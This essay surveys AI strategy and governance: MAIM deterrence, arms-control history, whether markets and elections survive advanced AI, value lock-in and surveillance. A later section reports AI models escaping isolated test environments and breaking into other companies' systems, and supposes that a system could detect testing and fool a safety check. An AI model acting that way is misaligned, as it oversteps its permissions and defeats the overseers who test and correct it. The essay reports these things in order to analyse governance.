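Each superpower avoided attacking the other because it could not have survived the retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies a similar idea to AI and calls it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The paper argues that if one country tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would feel threatened whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. They would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not start it.

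Rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or have an insider tamper with the model. If this failed, they might openly hack a data centre's cooling systems or the power plants it needs and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence would be very difficult. Putting the largest data centres underground would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and still not stop hackers or insiders.

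A threat to sabotage a data centre is more believable than a nuclear threat because carrying it out risks much less. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that a threat to start an all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because carrying it out risked Armageddon. However, a government would also be more tempted to carry out the sabotage, and the other side might retaliate.

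The larger problem is knowing when to act. A country that waited for a nuclear attack before retaliating could be fairly sure that one had taken place. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a country to attack first, based on what its spies believe about a rival's AI research. Unlike missile silos, that research is largely invisible to satellites.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose that one large AI project in 20 is a secret bid for dominance, and that spies correctly flag 90% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. The share of flagged projects that are really dangerous is

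(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

About two out of three attacks would hit a harmless project, and a country whose ordinary AI business had just been attacked would have good reason to retaliate.

Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck has no reason to stop trying. Unlike nuclear deterrence, sabotage also depends on striking at the right moment, because destroying a data centre achieves little once someone has copied the finished model to others.

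Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that MAIM already described the AI superpowers' position. If so, it hasn't deterred much yet, because AI research has kept speeding up. Perhaps rivals would act only at a later stage, but nobody has said publicly which one.

To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far from cities, and promising not to fortify them. They compare this promise to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which kept both superpowers vulnerable. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. They see the standoff as temporary. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only protect governments from one another and would do nothing for the citizens of either country, just as the nuclear balance did nothing for people in Prague when the Soviet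 Union invaded in 1968.

### How long did arms control take?

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto its own punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union, which was already building its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and discuss inspections later. A UN commission approved the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

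Some have proposed a similar international consortium for advanced AI, though Hendrycks and colleagues say it has attracted little interest from policymakers. It would face the same dispute over who must give something up first. Other countries would have to trust the leading country's promise, as China would in Aschenbrenner's proposed deal.

The superpowers reached agreements only after they had frightened themselves in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A year later they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union, which saw inspection as spying, offered three and the Americans wanted seven. They first limited long-range missiles in 1972, when each side could count the other's silos by satellite without permission. By then both sides also had the large arsenals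 that, in Aschenbrenner's view, make cheating less worthwhile.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the same year, had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' doubts about a pause in AI development that no one can verify. Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles but easier than limits on biological weapons, because data centres are easy to find but it is hard to tell what work is done inside them.

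AI might help with inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an AI inspector that would examine a project's code and report only whether the project broke the rules, without revealing secrets to the other side. That would answer the objection the Soviet Union raised in 1963, if both countries could trust the inspector.

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks the United States and China should move now from brinkmanship to détente and work together to keep others from getting dangerous models, as the nuclear powers tried to do with bombs. He compares 2026 to the years between 1945 and 1949, when only the Americans had the bomb. He thinks China's leaders have rational grounds to fear an American cyberattack and may act preemptively, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a first step towards controlling its chip factories. He also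 wants someone to work out a doctrine for AI, as Kissinger did for nuclear weapons.

Ferguson argues that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China should want to discuss them because it is behind. Talks may be in China's interest, but the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it rejected controls that might have kept it behind. China has similar reasons to refuse a deal that preserves an American lead. An agreement would be more attractive to China if it also limited what the United States could do next.

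Ferguson wants all AI companies to stop releasing more advanced models to the public when criminals and hostile states are sure to use them. This could prevent some terrible attacks, but it would leave the best AI with a few companies and governments, and such exclusive access makes a coup easier.

### Spies, coups and false alarms

Americans began to resemble their adversary in some ways. From 1947 the government investigated the loyalty of millions of its employees, and thousands lost their jobs over their opinions or their friends. Milestone Documents' *Long Telegram* cites these purges as an example of what Kennan had warned against.

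The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, applies this history to AI in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He writes that there were many Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. He expects that trying to make AI perfectly safe would fail and that people would also lose their liberty. He wants no company, government or AI to have a monopoly on intelligence.

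Barak is right that a real threat doesn't justify every response to it. But he presents the choice as one between freedom and safety, and many of the purges did not make the country safer. By the time Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign in 1950, defectors and codebreakers had already exposed most of the important spy rings. That year the authorities accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, of being a communist. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. American AI companies also rely heavily on Chinese researchers, and a similar campaign could drive the best of them to China.

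Fear of the enemy also kept voters out of major decisions. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 after an almost entirely secret debate.

People in poorer countries suffered far more from the Cold War than people in richer ones. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions, and the United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Even if the rivalry made governments elsewhere treat people better, it probably did not do so in Iran or Guatemala.

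The world came close to nuclear war several times. Suleyman describes accidents and close calls with nuclear weapons as regular and underreported. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. AI might have judged the data better than Petrov did, but an AI attack could unfold too quickly for anyone to doubt the alarm.

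We know that these incidents ended well, and it is tempting to conclude that deterrence is safe. Suppose we start out undecided between two theories, one on which the chance of nuclear war was 0.1% a year and another on which it was 2%. The chance of getting through 45 years without a war is 0.999⁴⁵, or about 96%, on the first theory, and 0.98⁴⁵, or about 40%, on the second. The peace should therefore raise our confidence in the safer theory from 50% to

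0.96 / (0.96 + 0.40) ≈ 70%.

That leaves a 30% chance that we were just lucky. The true chance may be higher because of survivorship bias. If a war would have left no one to study the period, any historian looking back would necessarily find that it hadn't happened. The long peace is still some evidence, because a nuclear war would probably have left many survivors, whereas losing control of a superintelligence might leave none.

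Choosing the Cold War as the model introduces a similar bias, because it ended with the liberal side intact and its opponent gone. Britain and Germany were rich countries that traded heavily with each other before 1914, and their rivalry ended in a world war.

| Lesson | What supports it | Where AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| A free country can outlast its rival by staying healthy at home | The Soviet Union broke up suddenly after its ruling party split, much as Kennan had thought possible | Machines don't tire or change sides, and a short lead might decide the contest |
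| Rivalry makes governments treat people better | Fear of revolution brought reforms after 1917; welfare spending in the two blocs rose together in the 1970s; officials worried that segregation helped Soviet propaganda | Rulers have less to fear from people they don't need, though voters and allies may still matter for a time |
| Deterrence keeps the peace | The superpowers never fought a nuclear war, though they came close | Rivals can't easily see a dangerous project, would have to strike first, and might strike the wrong one or strike too late |
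| Rivals can agree on limits | The superpowers limited tests and missiles once they were roughly equal and could check on each other | Progress is faster and software is easier to hide, though AI inspectors might help |

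## Would markets and elections work in the far future?

Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* makes the fullest case that liberal institutions would still be worth having centuries or millennia from now, when AI may have transformed the economy and people or machines may have settled other star systems. In one future they describe, humans and AIs on countless planets trade with one another and govern themselves democratically, under common rules that get looser as they cover more of space.

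Economists and political theorists have standard arguments for markets and democracy, and each argument holds only under certain conditions. Goldstein and Salib go through the arguments and ask whether AI, space settlement or extremely fast growth would break those conditions. They think the conditions would mostly still hold. This method can show that markets and elections would still do good if people kept them, but not that people would be able to keep them.

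The philosopher Andreas Schmidt had already defended long-term liberalism on other grounds in *The freedom of future people* (2023), arguing that anyone who values freedom now has reason to care about freedom in the far future too. Goldstein and Salib care about results, so a system that reliably made people better off than liberalism does should change their minds, though it need not change Schmidt's.

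### What Marx got wrong

Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists with Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, as employers pushed wages down and wealth and power gathered in a few hands. He projected these trends forward and predicted a crisis that would end capitalism. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his day and voters built welfare states. Nobody could have foreseen the details, such as the shift from coal mining to jobs like operating an ultrasound scanner. Goldstein and Salib think Marx failed to account for how markets and governments would react, and that writers on AI are repeating his mistake.

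Marx's failed prediction is a fair warning against confident predictions of doom, but it is weak evidence that the next transformation will go well, because it is a single case that we picked knowing how it ended. Some of the reactions that proved him wrong also happened because workers could strike and governments feared revolution, as Norway's did in 1919. AI may remove both pressures. Marx's followers caused much of the fear of revolution, so his prediction may have helped to prevent the outcome he predicted.

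The improvement was also slow. British wages lagged well behind output for several decades of early industrialisation, and most British men still could not vote when Marx published *Capital* in 1867. Their grandchildren did better because nothing had made the old arrangement permanent. If a small group could entrench itself within a few years of AGI, people might not have decades to win similar gains.

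### Prices, planners and asteroids

One argument for markets is that prices reflect information no planner has. The economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can act on it but couldn't write it down. A tenant may not know what a shorter commute is worth to her until she has to choose between a flat at $1,200 a month and one closer to work at $1,500. An AI could process far more data than Soviet planners, but Goldstein and Salib think it would still need people to make choices like this. On a stronger version of the argument, the tenant's preference doesn't exist until she chooses.

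AI could weaken this argument considerably. An assistant that had followed the tenant for years might predict her choice better than she could, and a planner could collect such predictions without a market. But Goldstein and Salib also argue that even a perfect planner could only match a competitive market with no market failures. In theory, such a market is Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

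We can't infer much about imperfect markets and planners from the theoretical result that perfect ones do equally well. In theory, a government can also reach any efficient outcome, however equal, by first redistributing money through lump-sum taxes, which people can't reduce by changing what they do. Partly because real governments don't know what each person could earn, they mostly tax income and spending instead, which discourages some work. An AI that knew enough about everyone to set perfect lump-sum taxes might also know enough to plan the economy.

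Goldstein and Salib therefore concentrate on market failures, and expect several to shrink. AI agents could make bargaining cheap, as Krier also hopes. People who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish reasons to look after the distant future. A larger population would make research cheaper per person, because everyone can use the same discovery. A discovery that costs $1 billion would cost $100 each for 10 million people, but only 10 cents each for 10 billion.

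They also argue that harmful side effects are nearly always local, like the risk of a car crash. But an engineered virus or a misaligned superintelligence could harm everyone, and such side effects matter most for existential risk.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that whoever first reaches the resources in space might keep a monopoly on them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. An owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. In a Forethought interview, they added that new companies could always put up more solar collectors around the sun. They prefer private claims of moderate size to common ownership or an equal split among everyone. Common ownership would give nobody much reason to invest,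 and an equal split would force a mining company to bargain with billions of owners.

Trade moves resources to people who can use them better, but it doesn't undo a windfall. Suppose a company claims an asteroid worth $1 trillion and sells it for that price to a better mining company. The first company still has $1 trillion to spend on more asteroids or on influencing politicians. Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments might auction property in space, which is better because the public would receive the $1 trillion. But someone would have to be strong enough to stop a company from taking the asteroid without paying, as the US government was strong enough to break up Standard Oil.

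Competition also rewards invention, and Goldstein and Salib see no clear sign that useful ideas will run out. They use this to answer MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that trade might end. If two civilisations each wanted as much of the universe as possible, valued every extra piece equally and didn't mind waiting, they wouldn't swap territory, since anything one gained the other would lose. But one could specialise in engines and the other in computers, and they could exchange designs. The expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach every year, so better engines would let both civilisations reach more of them. The reply seems right, as long as neither expects the other to use the engines for an attack.

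### What would elections still be good for?

Goldstein and Salib concede most on the argument that many heads are better than one. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of picking the better of two policies. A majority of three voters will pick it

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%

of the time, and a majority of 101 voters about 98% of the time. But a single AI that was right 99% of the time would beat all 101 of them, so the votes add less as technology improves. The calculation also assumes that voters make up their minds separately. If they all ask the same AI, they will all be wrong together, and 100 million votes will contain no more information than one.

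They see no obvious reason why leaders who need millions of supporters would stop providing public goods. In the interview, however, they discuss how AGI could make autocracy more competitive by removing a ruler's need for human supporters. That greatly weakens the argument, because selectorate theory predicts bad outcomes under a leader who needs no supporters.

Goldstein and Salib's best argument for elections is that elections correct mistakes. Voters can throw a government out when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more in the future, because nobody will know which policies suit the unfamiliar conditions, and because a dictator who never aged could keep a bad policy going for centuries.

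That argument is persuasive for mistakes that unfold slowly and that a new government can reverse. If AI packed ten years of change into each year, a government elected for four years would be in office for 40 years' worth of change before the next election. If it had let someone build a superintelligence that nobody could control, its successor could not undo the mistake.

Elections, parliaments and rights also help people with conflicting values to compromise. Values could vary much more if enhanced humans, digital copies of human minds and AIs of many designs live together. Goldstein and Salib hope that public debate would improve those values over time. MacAskill is less hopeful, because people may avoid arguments that threaten what they already want. Goldstein and Salib answer that people who avoid unwelcome ideas win no converts, because anyone trying to persuade others risks changing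 their own mind. They accept that this favours progress only if true ideas spread better than merely catchy ones, which is far from certain if AI systems choose what most people read.

### Could one set of values last forever?

Debate can't improve laws that people no longer have the power to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in their 2022 report, discussed earlier in connection with coups, that AGI could make one set of values permanent. Even the most rigid regimes of the past changed, because their founders died and successors interpreted the founders' words differently. An institution with AGI could store a detailed description of its founders' values, or a working copy of a mind that held them, and consult it when disputes arose. Its officials and soldiers could all be AIs with the same values.

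Such an institution would have little trouble with copying errors. Suppose that in any year each stored copy has a 1% chance of getting a given detail wrong. If the institution keeps three copies, which fail independently, and goes by the majority, the chance of an error is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

With five copies, it is about 0.001%. The institution could keep its instructions intact for an extremely long time by repairing faulty copies each year and adding more. If nobody could defeat it from outside, it might never have to change.

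The case for lock-in used to be much less developed. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his account of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". It linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote the 2022 report.

Goldstein and Salib don't dispute that lock-in is technically feasible, but they doubt that any institution would become dominant enough to attempt it, so they treat lock-in as mainly a political question. The 2022 report suggests that groups with different values might strike a permanent bargain and have AI enforce it. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts and laws already vary in strength and duration, and they question why anyone would choose one that can never be undone.

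A country that expected a rival to overtake it for good would have no use for a treaty that the rival could tear up ten years later. It would want a guarantee that held even after it had lost all its power, and AI might be the only thing able to provide one. Even two liberal democracies could accept such a deal to avoid a war. Whether the deal was a disaster would depend on its terms and on whether it left people any way to amend it.

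### Viatopia and the long reflection

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues that people need something to aim for during the transition to superintelligence. He proposes "viatopia", a society that is on track for a near-best future even though it doesn't yet know what that future looks like. Such a society would probably be rich and safe from catastrophe, keep its options open, and have institutions that helped better arguments win. He rejects aiming for a utopia because the perfect societies that earlier generations imagined often look appalling now. He also rejects just fixing the most urgent problem of the day, because superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will have to decide, for example, whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to prepare for it.

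Goldstein and Salib prefer to improve things step by step, and they worry that viatopia sounds liberal but would not be in practice. They criticize its formal definition as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This definition appears in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*

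They imagine two strategies. In one, a small group of well-meaning people seizes power and ends democracy. This has a 20% chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum. The other strategy keeps markets and elections and is certain to produce a society worth 45%. The coup is worth only

0.2 × 50% = 10%

on average, but it is the only strategy with any chance of reaching viatopia. Goldstein and Salib say they aren't certain which one MacAskill's view recommends.

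The example shows that it would be foolish to pursue a threshold regardless of the harm, but MacAskill doesn't tell anyone to do that. In his footnotes, he counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome. Critics of the coup can therefore deny that the result is near-best if they think a dictator's seizure of power taints everything after it.

As an argument for liberalism, the example depends entirely on its invented numbers. It assumes that liberal institutions are sure to survive and that a failed coup leaves nothing of value. Changing these assumptions changes the result:

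| Version of the example | Value of attempting the coup | Value of the liberal strategy |
|---|---|---|
| As Goldstein and Salib give it | 10% | 45% |
| The liberal future is worth only 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Liberal institutions have a 20% chance of surviving, and nothing of value remains if they fall | 10% | 9% |
| A failed coup leaves democracy exactly as it was | 46% | 45% |
| A failed coup leads to a tyranny worth −50% | −30% | 45% |

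Real coup attempts have ended in many ways. Germany's republic survived the Kapp Putsch, while other attempts have led to civil war. A better reason to reject the coup is that people who think they are good enough to rule everyone else will tend to overestimate both their chance of success and how well they would govern.

Ord and MacAskill earlier proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill suggested it might be worth spending centuries on this. Goldstein and Salib object that free societies keep changing. At 3% growth a year, the economy would be about 370 times larger after 200 years, so people could reflect before the great changes only if someone first prevented those changes, which might require banning AI development and space settlement.

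The objection is weaker if people postpone only the steps they can't reverse, such as claiming other star systems. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, so energy use could grow by 3% a year for about 1,000 years, or by 30% a year for about 120 years, before anyone needed another star. Enforcing even this limited ban would be hard, since a single ship could break it. MacAskill has moved away from the idea that reflection must take centuries, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

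Letting AI do the reflecting creates another problem. Suppose it thinks for the equivalent of a million years in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people find repugnant. If society had to obey, self-government would end. If the AI instead had to persuade people, as everyone else does, Goldstein and Salib think it might achieve little because its ideas would seem so odd. But an AI that had thought for so long might be able to persuade people of almost anything, including things that aren't true, and that danger seems at least as serious.

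### Boundaries instead of a shared goal

Viatopia and the long reflection both presuppose that society should have a shared goal. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes a liberalism that doesn't require one. (Clippy is a nickname for an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.) In his account, people and AIs with different goals can share a civilisation if they respect certain boundaries, cooperate on terms that benefit each other, and leave one another some freedom. He adds that liberalism needs force to defend itself against those who refuse to live this way.

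Even small differences in values could be disastrous if everyone tried to remake the universe. Two people who both want to fill it with happiness, but disagree slightly about what happiness is, would each regard the other's perfect universe as mostly wasted. Under Carlsmith's liberalism, they could each have part of the universe and leave the other alone.

Laine takes up this idea in his case for technologies of liberalism and also explains its limits. It is often unclear where one person's boundary ends, such as whether wild animals own their territory or whether a government may tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. New technology also moves the boundaries. Giving everyone as much computing power as they like seems harmless today, but it would be a terrible idea if people could use it to torture conscious digital minds at home. Rights that nobody could ever revise would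 therefore also be a kind of lock-in.

Liberalism also tells people very little about what to do with their freedom. Laine compares it to a plumber who installs the pipes and lets the owner choose what to run through them. Someone must also enforce the boundaries, which takes a great deal of power, and that attracts people who want the power for other reasons. Democracy eases this problem by letting citizens have a strong government that they can dismiss. But if free competition lets someone grow stronger than the enforcer, the boundaries will stop protecting anyone.

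### Values that seek only growth

Carlsmith has studied this last danger separately, by asking whether good values can compete. He assumes that human workers eventually can't compete with AI, but human values still might if capable AIs worked on people's behalf. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy people could then do everything a paperclip-maker did, such as building factories and saving money, and differ only in how they used the proceeds.

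The trouble comes from rivals who don't want to use the proceeds for anything. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 3% a year. The other spends a little more on music, holidays and looking after the old, and grows by 2%. After 500 years the first group is richer by a factor of

(1.03 / 1.02)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 130,

and owns more than 99% of everything. Neither group has broken a law or attacked anyone.

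Agreements can't solve this in the way they might solve an arms race. Two countries in an arms race would both rather spend the money on something else, so each has a reason to sign, but a group that values growth for its own sake has nothing to gain from slowing down. Groups with good values may have other handicaps, such as a reluctance to lie or a need to protect fragile human bodies. Liberal countries have done well for perhaps two centuries, but that is limited evidence that they could compete with the full range of possible rivals.

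There are reasons to be less worried. The slower group in the example is still getting richer, and could live well on its small share if the law or its own defences protected it. Space may favour defenders, because attackers have to cross enormous distances. The fast-growing group would also need intelligence and inventiveness, and Carlsmith thinks consciousness might come with them, though nobody knows. But he still finds it plausible that unlimited competition would end very badly, and thinks the best futures would require restraining it a good deal. He finds the remedy frightening too, because a government able to stop anyone from creating such rivals could also end experiment and dissent.

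Goldstein and Salib reject Carlsmith's assumption that a good future needs some powerful agents who care about good things. They point out that markets make selfish people useful to one another. A drug company, for example, can cure patients without caring about them. For the same reason, they aren't sure that locked-in values would do much harm, as long as those who held them traded in efficient markets under a democratic government.

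This argument works only if getting what you want is the same as being well off. The economic theory behind it measures welfare by how well preferences are satisfied, and markets give more weight to the preferences of those with more money. In an economy made up entirely of unconscious AIs, one that wants paperclips and another that wants staples could trade until neither could gain any more. The result would be perfectly efficient, although nobody in it would feel anything. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that lock-in is more worrying if welfare consists of things like pleasure, art or friendship, which is a large concession because many people think it does.

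### Voters that can be copied

Elections could correct some of this by moving money towards beings whose lives matter. But they work partly because it is hard to create new voters who will vote the way you want. Raising a child takes years, and the child may grow up to vote against its parents. Goldstein and Salib accept that AI could remove this obstacle. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives every AI a vote, and creating and registering a copy costs $10. Anyone who spent slightly more than $1 billion could outvote the entire human population.

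They expect markets to cope better than elections, since one trader can already direct millions of transactions a day. If an AI does what its owner wants, the law can punish the owner for the AI's misdeeds. AIs with goals of their own would need legal rights and duties, so that they would have something to lose by behaving badly.

For elections, Goldstein and Salib would consider denying the vote to AIs that act for a particular person, because that person already has a vote. AIs with their own values might be allowed to vote, with a limit on their total share of the vote or on how fast they could reproduce. Another possibility is to require that new AIs vary randomly in their politics, or that developers build basic liberal values into all of them. In the interview, they said they would rather extend the vote to AIs with their own values than hand decisions over to a superintelligence.

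Each of these rules has a weakness. Telling an AI's own values from its maker's would be difficult, and makers would have good reason to hide the difference. Limiting AIs' total share of the vote would still leave them with considerable influence if they all voted the same way. With 20% of the votes, they would need the support of just over 37.5% of human voters for a majority. Building liberal values into every AI would protect elections from some abuses, but whoever decided what counted as liberal would shape much of the future electorate.

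Goldstein and Salib think many of these rules would have to go into constitutions, where ordinary majorities couldn't change them. They leave open whether AIs have well-being that should count. If AIs are conscious, a fixed limit on their votes could leave most of the population permanently under-represented. If they aren't, every vote they receive takes influence away from someone who can suffer.

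## Can a free state control dangerous AI and stay free?

Elections, courts and newspapers restrain people, but they can't directly restrain a misaligned AI, which has no career to lose and no fear of prison. They can still influence the people who build it, by making it more likely that someone notices a danger, speaks up and gets the project stopped. But a government strong enough to stop AI development could also threaten its citizens' freedom.

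### Do free institutions help against misaligned AI?

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed bad meat, and the government did not admit the truth until 1992. American AI companies have disclosed some failures much sooner. In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems, and that Meta admitted one of its models had hacked a company.

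Employees of AI companies also raised concerns. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade", which put pressure on lawmakers. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

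The publicity did not stop the race. OpenAI paused parts of its development after the Hugging Face break-in but released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". When the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown that month, the House of Representatives had one week left in session before the midterm elections.

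Elections are slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November 2026, it will grow about 100-fold in the two years between congressional elections. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Voters also respond mainly to problems they can see. About 33 local measures restricting data centres passed in the 2026 midterms, but Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes them mostly to worries about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. If a dangerous AI behaved well until it was too late to stop it, voters would see no problem to respond to.

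Markets are liberal institutions too, but here they make dangerous AI harder to control. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports growing agreement that AI development may soon have to slow down, but no company thinks it can risk slowing down alone. Anthropic did later delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies also lobby lawmakers, who know far less about these systems than the companies do.

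Liability could make carelessness expensive. Representative Ro Khanna wants both civil liability and criminal penalties for companies whose AI breaks the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). That works well for ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. Preventing this is worth up to $1 trillion to society, but to the shareholders it is worth only

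0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

If the damage includes everyone's death, nobody will be left to sue.

Voters can't reverse a fatal mistake, so it matters a great deal whether small failures come first. The break-ins of 2026 are somewhat encouraging, because they did limited harm and people noticed. But a more capable system might detect when people are testing it and hide what it would do later.

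Several safeguards could then fail together. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens have to follow an argument to judge it, and they have to recognise an abuse to contest it. Rost's subject is a superintelligence with authority to govern, but the point also applies to people trying to oversee one. Suppose auditors, courts, journalists and employees each have a 30% chance of missing a danger. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is

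0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%.

If all four rely on one safety test, and the AI has a 30% chance of fooling it, the chance is 30%.

Free institutions therefore seem better at discovering that AI is dangerous than at stopping it, and they help most while people can still understand the systems and switch them off. That is a reason to give governments more power to intervene early.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks caution has had little to do with this, because people cannot put a ball back.

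His main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to build. Real ones need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but physicists in the 1930s could not have been sure of that. If anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, cities would soon have been destroyed.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent their citizens from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and people's motives vary widely enough that somebody will want to cause destruction.

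Suppose 10 million people could build a city-destroying weapon, and one in 5 million of them would use it in any given year. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

Punishing people after they cause harm would not be enough, so Bostrom considers what near-perfect prevention might look like. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI would watch the recordings, and officers would step in when something looked suspicious. For dangers from states, such as an arms race, he considers a world authority strong enough to make every state comply.

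Bostrom does not say that the hypothesis is true or that anyone should build this system now. He accepts that the system could help a despot, and that a world government could become a tyranny with no rival to bring it down. Even if today's officials are trustworthy, their successors may not be, and they would inherit the cameras. If permanent tyranny is as bad as destruction, a system that removes a 5% chance of destruction but adds a 10% chance of permanent tyranny makes things worse.

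The more people who can build dangerous AI, the more surveillance a state would need to control it. The most advanced models now need huge data centres, which a government can watch without watching anyone's home. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved roughly every eight months since 2012, according to *AGI governments and free societies*. If that continued and the price of computing stayed the same, a model that cost $1 billion to train today would cost about $5.5 million in five years and $30,000 in ten. Inspectors would then have to watch millions of people instead of a few dozen buildings.

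### Falling out of the corridor on either side

*AGI governments and free societies*, by Bullock, Hammond and Krier, argues that a country could leave the narrow corridor through changes that look like good administration. Governments can regulate only what they can see, and AI lets them see much more. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and the police mostly ignore it. If AI made every minor offence visible, a government could fully enforce laws that nobody expected it to, or choose whose offences to punish.

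Automation could also concentrate power within the government. When software makes decisions that thousands of officials used to make, control passes to the few people who set its rules. This need not make the decisions worse. The American tax agency audits many low-income families because their returns are simple enough for crude software to check, and Bullock and colleagues hope better AI could check rich people's complicated returns. But replacing officials who use their own judgement also removes people who could refuse an order.

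On the other side of the corridor, the state becomes too weak to enforce its rules, including any on dangerous AI. Companies, criminals and ordinary citizens could use AI to create complicated financial structures, false identities and more transactions than any agency could follow. Governments may be slow to respond even with good tools. In one trial, a model identified fake companies and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure.

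Bullock and colleagues recommend using AI to strengthen the state while limiting what it can learn and who can direct it. Privacy technology could let an inspector confirm one fact without seeing anything else. Human officials would remain answerable for decisions, and elected politicians would oversee the AI that carried them out. Governments would also try new arrangements locally and rehearse for failures before AGI arrived. These ideas are sensible for a government that wants to stay within limits, but they would do little to make an unwilling government accept them. Limited inspection is the most promising for AI safety, because it could check the size of a training run without exposing a company's secrets or its customers' conversations.

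### Temporary powers that stay

In Windows on Theory, Barak also applies his warning about the McCarthy era to electronic surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), although he writes that the agency was dealing with real terrorists.

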